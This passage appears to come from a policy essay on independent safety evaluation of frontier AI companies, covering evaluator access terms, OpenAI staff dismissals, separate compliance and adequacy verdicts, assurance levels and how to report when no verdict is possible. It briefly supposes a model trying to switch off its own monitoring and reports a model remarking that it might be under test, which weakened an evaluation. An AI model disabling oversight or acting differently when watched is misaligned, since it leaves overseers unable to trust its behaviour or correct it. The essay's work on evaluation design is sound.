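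| Terms | Who chooses the criteria | Who may publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Several evaluators cover the main risks and choose reasonable methods | The evaluator, with full editorial control; redactions are time-limited and for listed reasons | No payment may depend on the findings, and funding must survive an unflattering report |
| GovAI | Assessments cover at least agent monitoring, agent security controls and model alignment | The evaluator, in detail and at least quarterly | — |
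| OpenAI's principles | OpenAI names four areas, beginning with its own safety cases | The assessor, after the company has had time to fix problems and may have requested redactions | — |
| Apollo Research's principles | The developer makes safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute | The evaluator reports publicly | — |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo wrote the claims; the parties agreed on the models and periods | Apollo, though OpenAI can request redaction of the evidence | — |
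| Faculty at Anthropic | Faculty tests safeguards and alignment with human values | — | Anthropic |

OpenAI's text rests on two definitions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and that a safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company manages a risk adequately. Assessors are to ask whether the evidence holds up and whether the team followed the conditions in the safety case. The second question is about compliance, and the November pilots mostly leave it out. The first comes close to a question about adequacy, but the company writes the safety case, so an assessor who accepts its idea of "adequately" is still judging the company by its own rules.

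Apollo's principles share that weakness in theory, since they also start from developers' claims. Apollo reduces it by specifying in advance which claims a developer has to make, so that a company can't choose only the claims it is sure it can prove.

GovAI recommends continuous assessment, whereas Apollo will stay for four months. The question about escalation has no equivalent in an ordinary audit of documents. If Apollo found a model trying to switch off its own monitoring in the second week, a report at the end of the pilot would be too late. The Forum therefore says evaluators should have prompt and unfiltered access to the company's board.

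The Forum's conditions are the strictest, and people who would benefit from them wrote and signed many of them. Transluce's chief executive signed them, but two months later Transluce accepted a contract that falls well short of them, with access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. This may have been sensible, because an evaluator that holds out for everything may get nothing. But it suggests that evaluators will abandon voluntary minimum conditions whenever a company offers less, unless they all refuse together or a law fixes the minimum.

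Faculty's contract also conflicts with the letter, which rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company. Anthropic defended paying directly by citing urgency, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC. But even an unpaid evaluator can feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with a company.

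### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, while OpenAI was negotiating these contracts, it fired three employees, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

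All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. They regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was happening, given what Altman had promised.

No public evidence settles which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Whichever is right, the contract should list what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission, and the company should promise in writing not to punish them for it. Such a list would have shown the employees the limits on what they could share if OpenAI's account is correct, and protected them if theirs is. Without one, an evaluator should treat the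 silence of staff as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Two verdicts on one model

The report should give the compliance verdict and the adequacy verdict separately, each with its own criterion and anchor. In the cyber case, suppose the evaluator's contract allowed the novice trial and nine of the 300 novices broke into the copied network.

| | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Extra safeguards once a model solves 50% of the tasks | At most 1% of novices can break into a small firm's network |
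| Anchor | The company's framework, in the version in force on the day | The public body's limit of 100 break-ins a year |
| Evidence | A rerun of the 100 tasks, with logs | The trial, with logs |
| Result | 45 tasks solved | Nine of 300, or 3% |
| Verdict | Kept | Not met |

At a 3% success rate, 10,000 attempts a year would mean about 300 break-ins, three times the limit. The result is unlikely to be bad luck, because if the true rate were 1%, nine or more novices would succeed in fewer than one in 200 such tests.

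A company can also break its commitment while its model meets the adequacy criterion. This would happen if a later model solved 55 tasks, the company installed a strong filter of its own design instead of the safeguards it had promised, and none of 300 novices got past the filter. Under a single grade, this company and the first would look equally good or equally bad, although they need different remedies. The first has to protect the public better, and the second has to keep its commitment or change its framework openly.

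Companies will quote whichever verdict is more favorable to them. The contract can require anyone who quotes one verdict in public to quote the other as well, and the evaluator can help by putting both in the first paragraph of the summary.

### Following the rules and misleading the reader

Auditors of company accounts learned from an American criminal case, *United States v. Simon* (1969), that the two verdicts can diverge. Harold Roth, the president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, had been taking money out of the company to trade stocks. Continental lent the money to an affiliate, which lent it to Roth. By the time the auditors signed the accounts, the affiliate owed Continental about $3.5 million and couldn't repay it because Roth couldn't repay the affiliate. Most of the collateral for the debt was Continental's own shares and bonds. A footnote in the accounts disclosed the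 debt, but not where the money had gone or what the collateral was.

Three of the auditors stood trial for their part in the misleading accounts. Eight leading accountants testified for the defence that, apart from one error, the footnote was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles. The defence wanted the judge to tell the jury that this was enough to acquit. Instead, he told the jury that the critical question was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. He said that compliance with the profession's standards was evidence of good faith, "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive". The jury convicted, and the federal appeals court upheld the convictions.

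An evaluator in the cyber case could make a similar mistake. If the evaluator knew that the 45 solved tasks included every step of a break-in at a water company, but reported only that the score was below 50%, the report would be true but misleading.

But the case doesn't license evaluators to fail anyone they like. The auditors knew Roth was taking the money, and the prosecution had to prove they had acted in bad faith. The court could also apply a higher norm, because auditors certify that accounts present a company's position fairly. Frontier AI has no such norm with an agreed meaning, so an evaluator who looks beyond the company's rules has to say which criterion replaces them.

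### How much confidence a verdict carries

Readers can't tell from a verdict of "kept" or "not met" how hard the evaluator looked. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to indicate this, from the time-limited AAL-1 to the deception-resistant AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

A level describes the work behind the verdict, so a high level doesn't mean that the company performed well. In the cyber case, an auditor at the lowest level might rerun the 100 tasks and read the documents the company provided. This would support the statement that the model the auditor received solved 45 tasks, but the company could still have released a different version or withheld a worse result. To rule out those possibilities, the auditor would have to take records directly from the company's systems and keep checking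 after the release. Both audits could reach the verdict "kept", but a hospital or an insurer should rely much more on the verdict from the more thorough audit.

Evaluators should give each verdict its own level. Rerunning the tasks might leave little doubt about compliance, while the novice trial depends on guesses about real attackers. Apollo's pilot could produce very good research and still fall far short of the highest level, because the company under examination selects the staff and can withhold records.

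Accountants express the same idea through the wording of their conclusions. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who has done enough work for "reasonable assurance" states a positive conclusion, for example that the company complied in all material respects. "Limited assurance" requires less work, and the practitioner states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. Lay readers easily miss the difference, so a numbered level with a short explanation is probably clearer for AI evaluations.

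### Reporting without a verdict

Sometimes an evaluator is right to give no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 for which Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo doubted it could learn much without long further experiments. An evaluator less willing to disappoint a client could have truthfully reported that it found no problems, but readers would have learned nothing useful from that.

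The wording should let a reader tell why the verdict is missing. These examples continue the cyber case.

| Situation | What to write |
|---|---|
| No criterion exists | "We give no adequacy verdict on attacks against hospitals, because no public body has set a limit. Two of 50 testers disabled a copied booking system." |
| The company refused evidence | "On 3 May we asked for the logs of earlier test runs. The company refused, citing security. We cannot say whether 45 was the only score." |
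| The evidence doesn't exist | "The company kept no logs before April, so nobody can establish whether it tested earlier versions." |
| The test was uninformative | "The model referred to being tested in half of the runs. We draw no conclusion from its good behaviour." |
| The company reports a fix | "Nine novices broke in. The company says it has since closed the gap. We have not retested." |

The last row applies to METR and Redwood's review, because OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards and the evaluators had not verified this. It is reasonable to give a company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication, but the report should still include the finding, since readers also need to know how long the flaw existed.

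Where no criterion exists, the evaluator will feel some pressure to borrow the company's threshold, because it is the only number available. It's better to describe what the testers did and name the body that could set a limit. An evaluator who wants to propose a limit can do so in a separate recommendation.

When a company refuses to provide evidence, the evaluator has to judge how much of the conclusion the gap affects. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion if the gap matters to only one part of it, and no conclusion if the gap undermines all of it. If the company withheld the logs of ten of the 100 tasks, the evaluator could report on the other 90 and give the range of possible scores. If it withheld all the logs, the evaluator would have no basis for any statement about the score.

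A company that expects a bad result may prefer "undeterminable" to "not met", and can get it by withholding the evidence. Treating every refusal to share evidence as proof of failure would be unfair, because some records are too dangerous or too private to disclose. The better remedy is to word the criterion so that the burden of proof is on the company. If the criterion requires the company to show that at most 1% of novices can break in, and the company withholds the trial data, the evaluator can write "not met" without accusing it of hiding anything.
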